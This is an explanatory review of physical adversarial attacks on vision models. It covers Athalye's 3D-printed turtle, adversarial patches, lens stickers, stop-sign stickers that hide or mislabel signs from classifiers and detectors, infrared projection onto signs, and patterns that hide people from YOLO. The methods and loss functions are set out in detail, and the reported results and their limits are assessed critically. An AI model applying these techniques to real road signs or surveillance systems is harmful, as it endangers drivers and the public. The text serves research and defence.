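For flat pictures, T consisted of rotations, shifts, changes of size and brightness, and noise. Turning a solid object does something that none of these can imitate, since it hides part of the surface and brings another part into view. Athalye and colleagues left the object's shape alone and optimised its texture, the colour pattern that wraps around it. They treated the 3D rendering program, which draws the object in a given pose, as the transformation. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, a simple version of that program computes

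t(x) = Mx + b

where x is the texture written as a list of pixel values. Each pixel of the finished picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels. The matrix M holds the weights, and b supplies the background. If a picture pixel takes 70% of its colour from one texture pixel and 30% from another, its row in M contains 0.7, 0.3 and otherwise zeros.

This form makes the gradient easy to compute. If g is the gradient with respect to the picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. In the example, the two texture pixels receive 70% and 30% of that picture pixel's gradient. Texture on the far side of the object has zero weight, so it receives no gradient until another pose brings it into view. Rendering software already works out which point of the texture appears at each point of the picture, so Athalye and colleagues modified an existing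 program to output that information. They had to recompute M and b for every new pose.

The 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so a single correction like that of Sharif and colleagues would not have worked. Athalye and colleagues instead included random colour errors in T, along with changes in lighting and camera noise, so the optimised texture had to work even when the colours came out slightly wrong.

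### The turtle and the baseball

All the tests used Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had attacked, again with full knowledge of the model. The 200 simulated objects were ten 3D models, each with 20 textures, one for each randomly chosen target label.

| Test | Views of each example | Unaltered: correct label | Altered: correct label | Altered: target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
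| 1,000 flat images, simulated views | 1,000 | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated objects | 100 | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 100% | 10% | 59% |

The classifier misread about 30% of the simulated views even without an attack, so a count of all errors would be hard to interpret. Counting only views given the target label avoids this problem, because Inception v3 gave that label to just 0.01% of unaltered views. The pattern therefore accounts for practically all of the 96.4% and 83.4% target-label rates.

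Results varied much more among the simulated objects than among the flat images, with standard deviations of 21.7 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. A minority of the objects' textures worked much worse than the rest, so someone who picks one object and one target label can't count on getting the average result.

When the classifier didn't give the printed objects the target label, it often chose a related one. The second most common label for the turtle was "revolver," followed by "holster," and some photographs of the baseball were labeled "coffee" or "bakery." In total, the classifier mislabeled the turtle in 98% of photographs and the baseball in 90%, so the target rate understates how often the objects misled it.

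Labsix, the research group behind the objects, wrote in its public announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), that Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso at every angle. But in the paper's photographs, 18 views of the turtle and 41 of the baseball got some other label.

#### What two objects and one classifier can establish

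The 3D-printed turtle and baseball show that changing viewpoints don't always defeat an adversarial example, but two objects are too few to establish how often the method would work on objects in general. The researchers photographed them while walking around them and moving them up and down, and do not call these viewpoints random. If the photographs were independent random samples, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for the turtle and 10 for the baseball. More photographs of the same two objects would not show how well the method works on others. The tests on simulated objects are a better guide to variation between shapes and targets, but they did not involve a printer or camera.

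The result is also limited to one classifier. The designers had the gradients of Inception v3 and didn't test whether the turtle would mislead a second model. Inception v3 also didn't have to find the turtle in a larger scene, as a detector would. The simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth, far less than it does as a car approaches a road sign. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT doesn't guarantee success for views outside the chosen distribution, although their turtle kept its false label in photographs with very different lighting.

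EOT had a clearer effect on defences that randomly resize or shift each picture before classifying it, in order to disrupt an adversarial pattern. An attacker who knows about such a defence can add its random changes to T and optimise the pattern to work despite them. Athalye and colleagues reported that several published defences failed against this approach.

### Why more views need a more visible change

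In the two-cell example, a pattern designed for the front alone scored 6. The compromise scored only 2 in either view, because each cell helped in one view and hurt in the other. To score 6 in both views, each cell would have to change by 3, three times the original limit. The same conflict arises in a real network whenever a pixel change helps the attack from one angle and hurts it from another. Changes that help from every angle usually have a weaker effect, so the attacker needs more of them or larger ones.

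Athalye illustrates this in his guide with a photograph of a cat that Inception v3 labels as guacamole. To fool the model from a single view, he let each pixel change by up to 2 levels out of 255, but the false label disappeared when he rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees. To make the label survive rotations of up to 45 degrees either way, he allowed up to 8 levels. He chose both limits in advance and did not look for the smallest that would work, so the fourfold difference does not measure how much more change is needed.

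In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the simulated objects as for the flat images. Part of that gap may come from the weight λ, which the researchers fixed for the flat images but selected from four values for each object. The paper also notes more generally that robustness to rotation alone requires a smaller change than robustness to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. No change is large enough if T includes a transformation that replaces every pixel with random noise, because none of the pattern then reaches the classifier.

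Inception v3 dates from 2015, so the success rates of the turtle and the baseball are weak evidence about current models. EOT is still in use, however. *Tex3D* (2026) applies it to the textures of objects that a robot handles, in order to attack vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. In one comparison, the full method raised the rate of failed tasks from 11.8% to 81.1%, while random noise raised it only to 18.8%. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) still names two bottlenecks for 3D textures: surviving physical conditions and transferring to models other than the one used in the design.

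### A patch for scenes its maker never saw

The penalty in EOT keeps the altered turtle looking like a turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that restriction and allowed any pattern, however conspicuous, within a small area. They argued that many systems process images without a person checking each one, so an attacker may have no reason to hide the change. Even people who notice a colourful sticker may take it for art. Most defences at the time also assumed that an attacker would change each pixel only slightly, and a patch violates that assumption.

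An adversarial patch replaces part of the picture completely. Brown and colleagues describe this with an operator A(p, x, l, t), which takes a patch p, transforms it by t (for example by rotating or enlarging it) and pastes it into the image x at location l. With a mask m that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, the operator can be written as

A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t(p)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and t(p) is already in position at l. The first term keeps the picture outside the patch, and the second fills in the patch. The best patch for a target label ŷ is then

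p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L}[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here arg max_p means the patch p that makes the average largest. T is a distribution of patch transformations, L is a distribution of locations, and X is a set of training photographs.

The patch differs from the turtle mainly in averaging over X, the set of photographs. The turtle's texture was optimised for one particular object, but the photograph changes at every step of the patch's optimisation, so the patch can't depend on what is next to it. Wiyatno and colleagues call this kind of attack universal, meaning that a single alteration works on all or most inputs.

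A patch has to be trained to work across different photographs and positions. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) first optimised small digital patches for one photograph and one position each. When they shifted a patch by a single pixel, the classifier returned to the original label with high confidence. Moving the patch to another photograph also failed, unless they copied a strip of the surrounding picture with it. They got patches that they could move around only when they drew a new photograph and a new position at random for each training step.

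A pattern that works in many scenes may not work from many viewpoints. Other researchers had already found faint patterns that misled a classifier when added to almost any image file, but in preliminary experiments Athalye and colleagues found that these patterns were not especially robust to transformation. Brown and colleagues optimized their patch for different scenes, positions and some changes of view together.

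Sharif and colleagues needed photographs of the person who would wear the spectacle frames, but an attacker can make a universal patch without having a picture of its target or knowing where it will be used. As Brown and colleagues point out, one person can compute the patch and post it online, and others can print it without understanding how it works.

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on images from ImageNet, the same collection that the classifiers had learned from. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, often large and near the centre. Success on new pictures of this kind is weaker evidence that a patch would work in a different kind of scene, such as a crowded street filmed from a car.

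#### Patch size and transfer

Brown and colleagues compared four kinds of patch for making five ImageNet classifiers report a toaster. They optimised the first kind on all five models together and averaged its success over the same five. They designed and tested the second on a single model. The third was a transfer attack, designed on four models and tested on the fifth. The fourth, a control, was an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 test images.

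All three kinds of patch worked much better than the toaster picture, and success rose with size. According to a summary by Karmon and colleagues, a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. Brown and colleagues also disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign. The disguise again limited how the patch could look, and according to the same summary, the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar result.

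Karmon and colleagues used much smaller patches, covering 2% of the image, but under easier conditions. They designed and tested each patch on Inception v3 alone, without rotating or resizing it, and placed it in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With displayable colours, the patches made the target the most likely label in 74.1% of attempts, but with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%. Karmon and colleagues did not print any of the patches.

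Karmon and colleagues' results also varied widely with the choice of labels. On pictures of bananas, a patch aimed at "baseball" succeeded 98% of the time, while one aimed at "volcano" succeeded 6% of the time. On pictures of academic gowns, the baseball patch succeeded only 18% of the time. They suggest that a small patch can imitate a baseball's local texture more easily than a volcano's overall shape. Brown and colleagues' results with a toaster as the target may therefore not hold for other targets.

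Patch size still matters on recent models. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) designed a universal patch on one vision-language-action model and used it against another. The robot completed 79.75% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the camera image, 61.50% at 5%, 39.00% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%, the size that worked for Brown and colleagues.

*Vision Transformers* (2025) applied a patch attack developed for the older convolutional networks to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. With the patch present, the models failed to recognise a person in 40.04% to over 99% of pictures of people, depending on the model. These figures include any people that the model would have missed without a patch. The differences between models seemed to depend on the data and methods used in their initial training.

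#### The printed toaster

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the patch on an ordinary colour printer. They first photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table, VGG16's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

VGG16 was one of the five models used to design the patch, so this was a white-box attack. The evidence for it is a pair of photographs and a video, with no success rate. Brown and colleagues advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright, which suggests that it tolerates only moderate rotation. They also tried it on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app that they hadn't used in the design. The patch had some effect, but only when it took up a significant part of the image. They think the effect may have been limited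 because, unlike Sharif and colleagues, they had not optimised the patch for printing.

The banana was still in plain view in the second photograph, but VGG16 gives a single label, so the patch only had to outweigh the banana. Brown and colleagues argue that training teaches a classifier to detect the most salient item in a picture, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. They therefore predicted that an object detector would report a toaster where the patch is and still detect the other objects. Researchers who later wanted to hide people from detectors had to optimise for a different goal.

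Karmon and colleagues doubted that patches work by capturing all of the network's attention. They used gradients to find the pixels in patched images that could most easily be changed to restore the original label. Many of these pixels were outside the patch, on the main object, and in some images almost none were in the patch. If the explanation were right, one would expect them to be mainly inside it. This evidence is indirect, because the pixels that would most easily reverse the decision aren't necessarily the ones that caused it. Karmon and colleagues' patches were also a fifth of the size that Brown and colleagues needed, so the two kinds may not work in the same way.

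### A sticker on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter put the adversarial pattern on the camera lens instead of in the scene. They used a mostly transparent sticker with a few small dots, so the pattern appears in every picture the camera takes. They designed each sticker to make a classifier mistake one class of object for another, such as keyboards for computer mice, so it was universal only within that class.

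The optics restrict this attack severely. A dot on the lens is far out of focus and shows up in the picture as a large, translucent blur. Printing a smaller dot makes the blur fainter without making it smaller. The attacker therefore can't use the fine detail found in most adversarial patterns. Li and colleagues modelled the effect of one dot on a pixel x as

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · γ

where γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel, which is highest at the centre of the blur and fades towards the edge. They photographed scenes with and without real printed dots and adjusted the model until it reproduced what the camera recorded. EOT with random colour errors prepares a pattern for an imperfect printer. This method goes further, because the optimisation could choose only the positions of the dots and their colours from a short list that the researchers knew how to print.

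Li and colleagues ran a white-box attack on the classifier ResNet-50. They filmed five videos of 1,000 frames each through the stickers, from various angles and distances. ResNet-50 gave the target label in just over 52% of all frames and the correct label in 27%. The attack worked best on a street sign, which ResNet-50 labelled as a guitar pick in 605 frames, and worst on a coffee mug, which it labelled as a candle in 427. The 49.6% rate in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots, whereas the printed stickers had six.

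Unusual angles alone can mislead a classifier, and there are no matching videos filmed through a clean lens, so it is hard to judge how much the stickers reduced accuracy. How often the classifier gave the target label is better evidence. On ordinary ImageNet pictures without the dots, ResNet-50 labelled 85% of keyboards correctly and none as a mouse. In the video of a keyboard filmed through the sticker designed to cause that error, it labelled 548 of the 1,000 frames as a mouse.

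## Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues first published their stop-sign attack in July 2017, the same month that Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial signs posed little threat to moving cars. The attack used Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method that, like EOT, optimises one pattern over many views. Unlike the makers of the turtle, Eykholt and colleagues took many of these views from photographs of real signs. They also confined the pattern to areas where it could pass for graffiti.

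### How RP2 designs a sticker

RP2 looks for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS + E_{xᵢ∼X^V}[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)]

The first term, weighted by λ, penalises large changes. NPS is Sharif and colleagues' non-printability score. The last term is the loss J for the attacker's chosen label y*, averaged over a set X^V of pictures of the sign. This loss is low when the classifier f assigns that label to most of the pictures.

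M is a mask of ones and zeros, like the one in Brown and colleagues' patch formula. It removes every change outside the stickers, so the pattern never depends on altering the background. For example, if δ contains changes of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3 to three pixels and the mask values are 0, 1 and 1, only the last two changes remain.

The pictures in X^V show real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. Tᵢ fits the pattern to the sign in each picture, so if the sign is tilted, the pattern tilts with it. Eykholt and colleagues then used a computer to randomly crop the pictures, distort them and change their brightness.

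They also had to decide where the stickers should go, so they ran the optimisation twice, measuring the size of a change differently each time. The first run allowed changes anywhere on the sign and penalised the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm). Under this measure, changing one pixel by 2 counts the same as changing two pixels by 1 each, so the program can concentrate its changes where they have the most effect. Under the L2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues used, the single-pixel change counts as 2 and the two-pixel change as only 1.41, which favours spreading the change out. Eykholt and colleagues placed the mask over the areas that the first run had singled out and recomputed the pattern there with the L2 norm. The code for this step isn't public, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), a study of defences, had to reuse the published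 sticker positions.

### Two small classifiers and a phone on a car

Eykholt and colleagues trained both of the sign classifiers they attacked and had full knowledge of them. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one further layer. It distinguishes the 17 most common types of sign in a dataset of American road signs, and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The team trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it labelled 95.7% of its test pictures correctly.

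For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions. Five were 5 feet (1.5 metres) away, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees, and the farthest was 40 feet (12 metres) away, straight on. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position.

For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame because a car would probably not classify every one. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

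| Alteration | Classifier | Target label | Success, 15 positions | Success, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
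| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |

In the drive-by tests, LISA-CNN classified the unaltered stop sign correctly in every sampled frame, so its errors on the altered signs came from the patterns and not from distance or motion. Some misclassifications had small margins, however. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign.

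The method also worked on objects other than signs. Inception v3 classified a microwave with one sticker on it as a "phone" from nine of ten positions, and a coffee mug with one sticker as a "cash machine" from ten of fourteen.

No self-driving car took part in the sticker tests, although popular retellings often say the stickers fooled one. The car in the drive-by test only carried the phone, and the researchers later cropped the sign out of each frame by hand and ran their own classifiers on the crops. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (December 2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues did speculate that an autonomous vehicle driving past a stop sign with stickers would not see it, possibly leading to a crash, but they were discussing a newer set of stickers designed to fool a detector.

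### Why detectors still saw the sign

They needed the newer stickers because the original ones had failed on detectors. In October 2017 Lu and colleagues ran the published photographs and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then labels each region. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph printed in the RP2 paper. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones, and sharper versions of the videos did not help the attack.

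Lu and colleagues published no detection rates, saying that the effects were too strong to need significance tests. Their result is about transfer, since Eykholt and colleagues had computed the patterns for two small classifiers, not for a detector. A pattern made for a detector might still work, and Lu and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Their December paper presented patterns that fooled detectors, but it also noted, again with illustrations, that Faster R-CNN reliably detected the RP2 signs.

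Cropping accounts for some of the gap. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced their careful crops with looser, partly random ones, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in all of them, so looser cropping reduced the rate of the target label more than it increased the rate of the correct one.

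Resolution may matter too. Lu and colleagues suspected that an attacker has to alter fewer pixels to fool a model with a smaller input. Both classifiers shrink the crop to 32 by 32 pixels, nearly all of which belong to the sign. In the version of YOLO that Lu and colleagues describe, each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many.

A detector also gets many chances to find the sign. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 boxes. Suppose three of them cover a stop sign, with scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the detector reports anything above 0.25. A pattern that cuts only the first score to 0.05 doesn't hide the sign, because the other two boxes still score above 0.25. To fool a classifier, the attacker only needs one wrong label to score higher than the right one, even if the scores are as close as 37% and 31%.

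Detectors also use a sign's surroundings. *Seeing isn't Believing* measured this effect with a pattern meant to hide a stop sign from YOLO v3. Outdoors, the pattern worked in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole, but in only 53% when it had one. Indoors, with the pole, it worked in 92.4%. A laboratory test of a sign without a pole can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it would be on a street.

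### Patterns made for detectors

The RP2 team's December post showed a video in which stickers kept YOLO from detecting a stop sign in almost all frames until the camera was 3 or 4 feet away. The post gave no frame counts and few details of the method. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* provided both in July 2018 and changed RP2 in three ways.

The new loss was the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the picture:

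J_d = max_{s,b} P(s, b, "stop sign")

where s runs over the grid cells and b over the boxes in each. In the example with three boxes, the program first lowers the score of 0.7. As soon as that falls below 0.5, the second box has the highest score and becomes the target, and so on until all three are below the threshold. The researchers also placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, because early patterns had failed whenever the sign moved within the picture. They made these changes by computer, since fitting a pattern to photographs taken from many angles was more complicated. Lastly, they replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one on total variation, which gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away.

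The researchers filmed each altered sign, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until the sign left the frame. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not detect a stop sign. The attack on YOLO v2 was white-box, and the one on Faster R-CNN was a transfer attack.

| Setting | Alteration | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Poster | 85.6% | 85.9% |
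| Indoors | Two stickers | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | Poster | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Outdoors | Two stickers | 63.5% | 18.9% |

These figures are evidence against the claim that no physical pattern could fool a detector, but the attack's strength is hard to judge from them because the paper gives no matching counts for an unaltered sign. Its version of Faster R-CNN also reported only objects with at least 80% confidence, a strict threshold that makes misses more common with or without an attack. The researchers left open whether the attack would affect a complete control system. They also tried an appearing attack from within 10 feet (3 metres), which made YOLO v2 report nonexistent stop signs on a wall or cupboard in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called this result preliminary.

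#### ShapeShifter

Three months earlier, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, had attacked Faster R-CNN directly. They wanted it to report a stop sign as a person or a sports ball, which means that every region proposed around the sign has to get the wrong label. In simplified notation, they minimised

E_{x,t}[(1/m) Σᵢ L(rᵢ, y′)] + c · ‖s′ − s‖₂²

Here s is the original sign and s′ is the altered one. The program pastes s′ into a background photograph x after a random transformation t, and the detector proposes regions r₁ to r_m. L(rᵢ, y′) is the loss for the target label y′ in region i. A smaller c allows a more conspicuous pattern.

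Between its two stages, Faster R-CNN discards region proposals that overlap too much, and this all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient. In each round, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed gradients only through the second stage. They also left the white letters of STOP untouched so that people could still read the sign.

Indoors, they photographed printed signs from the same 15 combinations of distance and angle that Eykholt and colleagues used. The stronger "person" pattern gave the target label in 87% of photographs, and the stronger "sports ball" pattern in 40%. The rates for the fainter versions were 13% for "person" and 27% for "sports ball".

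The drive-by test is the most convincing from this period because a real stop sign stood next to the altered one as a control. Chen and colleagues drove towards the two signs at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting from about 200 feet (60 metres) away. They ran the detector on every frame and counted detections with at least 30% confidence. The detector found the real sign in every frame of all three videos.

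| Pattern | Frames | Altered sign reported as "stop sign" | Reported as the target | Nothing reported at the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | no target; "bird" in 6 | 361 |

Both targeted patterns were thus better at hiding the stop sign than at producing the label they were designed for. The test used only one video per pattern, so it covers little variety in weather, light or road.

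The patterns transferred unevenly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them on the 15 indoor photographs of each strong pattern, for 105 attempts per pattern. Their counts add up to 60 attempts in which these detectors still found a stop sign with the "person" pattern, 75 with the "sports ball" pattern and 102 with the untargeted one. One detector missed the "person" sign in 14 of 15 photographs, compared with 12 for the original target, while another never missed it. Chen and colleagues also point out that they attacked a general-purpose detector, and that a real safety system would have little reason to look for sports balls.

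Some critics doubted that the attack was worth the trouble. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) observes that covering a stop sign with a bag, or knocking it down, takes far less skill than computing stickers. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars must already prepare for missing ones. The objection is strong against attacks that hide the sign, since a bag does the same. It is weaker against a pattern that makes a car read a different sign, or one that human drivers would pass without noticing anything wrong.

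### Longer distances and more kinds of attack

Chen and colleagues' indoor patterns had worked poorly at wide angles, and the RP2 team's detector tests had started filming only 9 metres from the sign. *Seeing isn't Believing* extended the tests to 25 metres and 60 degrees, against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. For the hiding attack, it added a loss term to make the pattern disturb the detector's internal layers as well as its final scores. It also pasted the sign into realistic street scenes during optimisation, where earlier work had used random backgrounds.

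The backgrounds helped more. They raised the share of frames in which YOLO v3 failed to detect the sign from 31% to 53%, averaged over distances from 5 to 25 metres with the sign viewed straight on. Disturbing the internal layers raised the share further, to 60%.

For the appearing attack, the researchers nested a pattern for short range inside one for long range. Up close, the centre of the poster looks about as large to the camera as the whole poster does from far away, so it can carry its own pattern. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, at every angle tested. In sunshine, the rate dropped rapidly beyond 15 metres.

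Hiding attacks, by contrast, worked better from farther away, with an average success rate of 89% between 20 and 25 metres and 70% between 10 and 15. The researchers attribute this to the detector recognising signs more easily at close range. The far range matters more for braking, because a car that first detects the sign at 10 metres may not be able to stop in time.

In their road tests, a passenger filmed from a car that started 25 metres away. At 30 kilometres per hour, the hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads. The appearing attack succeeded in 76% and 78%, respectively.

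How well the hiding patterns worked on other detectors depended on which detector was used to make them. In tests on the researchers' outdoor videos, patterns made on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, while those made on YOLO v3 mostly succeeded in fewer than 20%. Mask R-CNN resisted YOLO v3 patterns meant to hide a sign, missing it in only 9% of frames, but it reported a false sign in 56.2% of frames when the pattern was meant to create one. The researchers attribute this to the model's high sensitivity to stop signs, which makes it unlikely to miss a real sign but prone to reporting false ones.

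#### Speed limits and YOLO v5

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked a 40 km/h speed-limit sign, because their test car recognised only speed limits. They trained YOLO v5 on 50 kinds of sign from a traffic-sign dataset. To imitate a camera in a moving car, they added blur and low resolution to the random variations of EOT. They then designed four attacks, each with its own loss. The loss for hiding the sign averages 1/(1 − P) over the boxes on the sign, where P is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. A box with P = 0.99 contributes 100 and one with P = 0.5 contributes 2, so the optimisation focuses on the boxes with the highest confidence.

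In the driving test, Jia and colleagues drove the last 30 metres towards each pattern at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour on a sunny day. For the transfer test, they used videos taken straight on over the same range. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded. For the two attacks that change the sign's label, a frame counts only if the detector reads the original sign correctly.

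| Goal | YOLO v5 (white-box, driving) | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Any wrong label | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Read 40 as 60 | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Create a false limit of 5 | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

On the four other detectors, hiding the sign was far easier than making them misread it in a chosen way. An attacker can hide a sign by damaging features that all the models rely on, but a specific misreading depends more on the details of one model. The high hiding rates may not carry over to a carmaker's detector, because Jia and colleagues trained all five detectors on the same collection of signs and a carmaker's would have learned from other pictures.

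The averages also hide large differences between conditions. At night, the pattern designed to make a 40 sign read as 60 almost never worked within 10 metres. The appearing attack nearly always failed beyond 25 metres in daylight. Most tests used signs mounted only 1.5 metres high. Raising one to 5.5 metres cut the 40-to-60 attack's success rate by 45% in the nearest 10 metres but increased it beyond 20 metres.

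Jia and colleagues then drove a 2021 car past two of the patterns, one meant to hide the sign from the detector and one meant to make the detector give it any wrong label. The car did not display the speed limit of 40 after passing either one. Wang and colleagues later re-measured attacks of this kind on several commercially available cars.

### Light that only the camera sees

All of these studies used visible patterns and detectors from before 2025, so their success rates are out of date. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues altered signs with near-infrared light instead of print. People can't see this light, but camera sensors often respond to it. A small device hidden near the road projects a pattern of the light onto the sign, which shifts the colours in the camera's picture while the sign looks normal to passers-by.

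A sticker has to look like graffiti or wear, and it stays on the sign as evidence. Infrared light needs no disguise, and once the attacker switches it off, an inspection of the sign would find nothing. But the attacker has to leave equipment at the roadside, and the attack fails if the camera has a filter that blocks infrared. Zimmer and colleagues assume that it has none, arguing that many carmakers leave the filter out because it adds cost, weakens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect.

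The light is also more limited than ink, because it affects mainly the red part of the picture and its effect shrinks as daylight gets stronger. Zimmer and colleagues therefore measured the colour shift at different light levels and built it into their simulation. They made the pattern from coarse squares, because the projection can't reproduce single pixels, and used EOT to account for misalignment and changes of view. Their attacker doesn't know the model's inner workings, but can submit pictures to the classifier and see the probabilities it returns. The attack can aim for a particular label, whereas earlier attacks with infrared lasers could only cause an unspecified error.

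The researchers tested the attack on image files and physical signs, against both classifiers and detectors. The physical tests covered several distances, angles and lighting conditions, and included a vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The researchers report success rates of "up to 100%", which is the best case, not an average. They also disclosed the attack to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two makers of camera sensors, but this does not show that the attack works on those companies' products.

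Zimmer and colleagues also propose a defence that checks the camera's image for the projected pattern. Its F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms, was as high as 99%.

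## Clothing that hides people from detectors

Unlike stop signs, which are flat, rigid and nearly identical, people differ in build, clothes and posture, and a pattern on cloth changes shape whenever the wearer moves. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) dealt with the variety of people but avoided the problem of cloth by printing their pattern on a cardboard square about 40 centimetres wide, which a person holds in front of the body to hide from the detector YOLO v2.

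### A printed board

Thys and colleagues searched for the pattern that minimises

L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

The last two terms, weighted by α and β, penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, as they did for the spectacle frames. L_obj is the highest score the detector gives to any box. Thys and colleagues tried three versions of this score: the probability that the box contains any object (the objectness), the probability that the object is a person, and the product of the two.

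To make one pattern work on many people, they ran YOLO v2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the current pattern onto everyone it found. They varied the pattern's size, rotation and brightness slightly at random each time, then adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's scores and repeated. The table shows how many people in new photographs the detector still found.

| Pasted patch | People detected |
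|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Pattern that lowers the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Pattern that lowers the product | 39.3% |
| Pattern that lowers the objectness | 26.5% |

The detector scores 100% on the clean photographs because its own findings there served as the answer key. The noise patch hid about 13% of people just by covering part of them, so the best pattern accounts for about 61 of the 74 percentage points lost. Lowering only the "person" probability worked poorly. A pattern can meet that goal by making the detector report a different object, and one of the patterns that lowered the product came out looking like a teddy bear.

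All these figures come from image files. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding the printed board. It seemed to work quite well when held in the right place, but the paper gives no success rate. The patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The researchers expected that a good simulation of clothing would let them print a similar pattern on a T-shirt.

### Folds, stretching and pose

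Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, showed why the simulation was necessary. When they recomputed the cardboard pattern on their own videos and printed it on a T-shirt, YOLO v2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames.

The random rotations and changes of size in ordinary EOT move a pattern as one piece, but a fold moves neighbouring points by different amounts. Xu and colleagues therefore added thin-plate-spline warping, a method named after the way a thin metal sheet bends. For a pixel at position p = (φ, ψ), the displacement in one direction is

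Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly, and the sum adds the bending. Each p̂ᵢ is a control point whose movement is known, and the program sets the numbers cᵢ so that the formula reproduces those movements. If a crease pushes one control point three pixels to the left and leaves its neighbour in place, the cloth between them moves left by roughly zero to three pixels. A second formula of the same form gives the displacement along the other axis.

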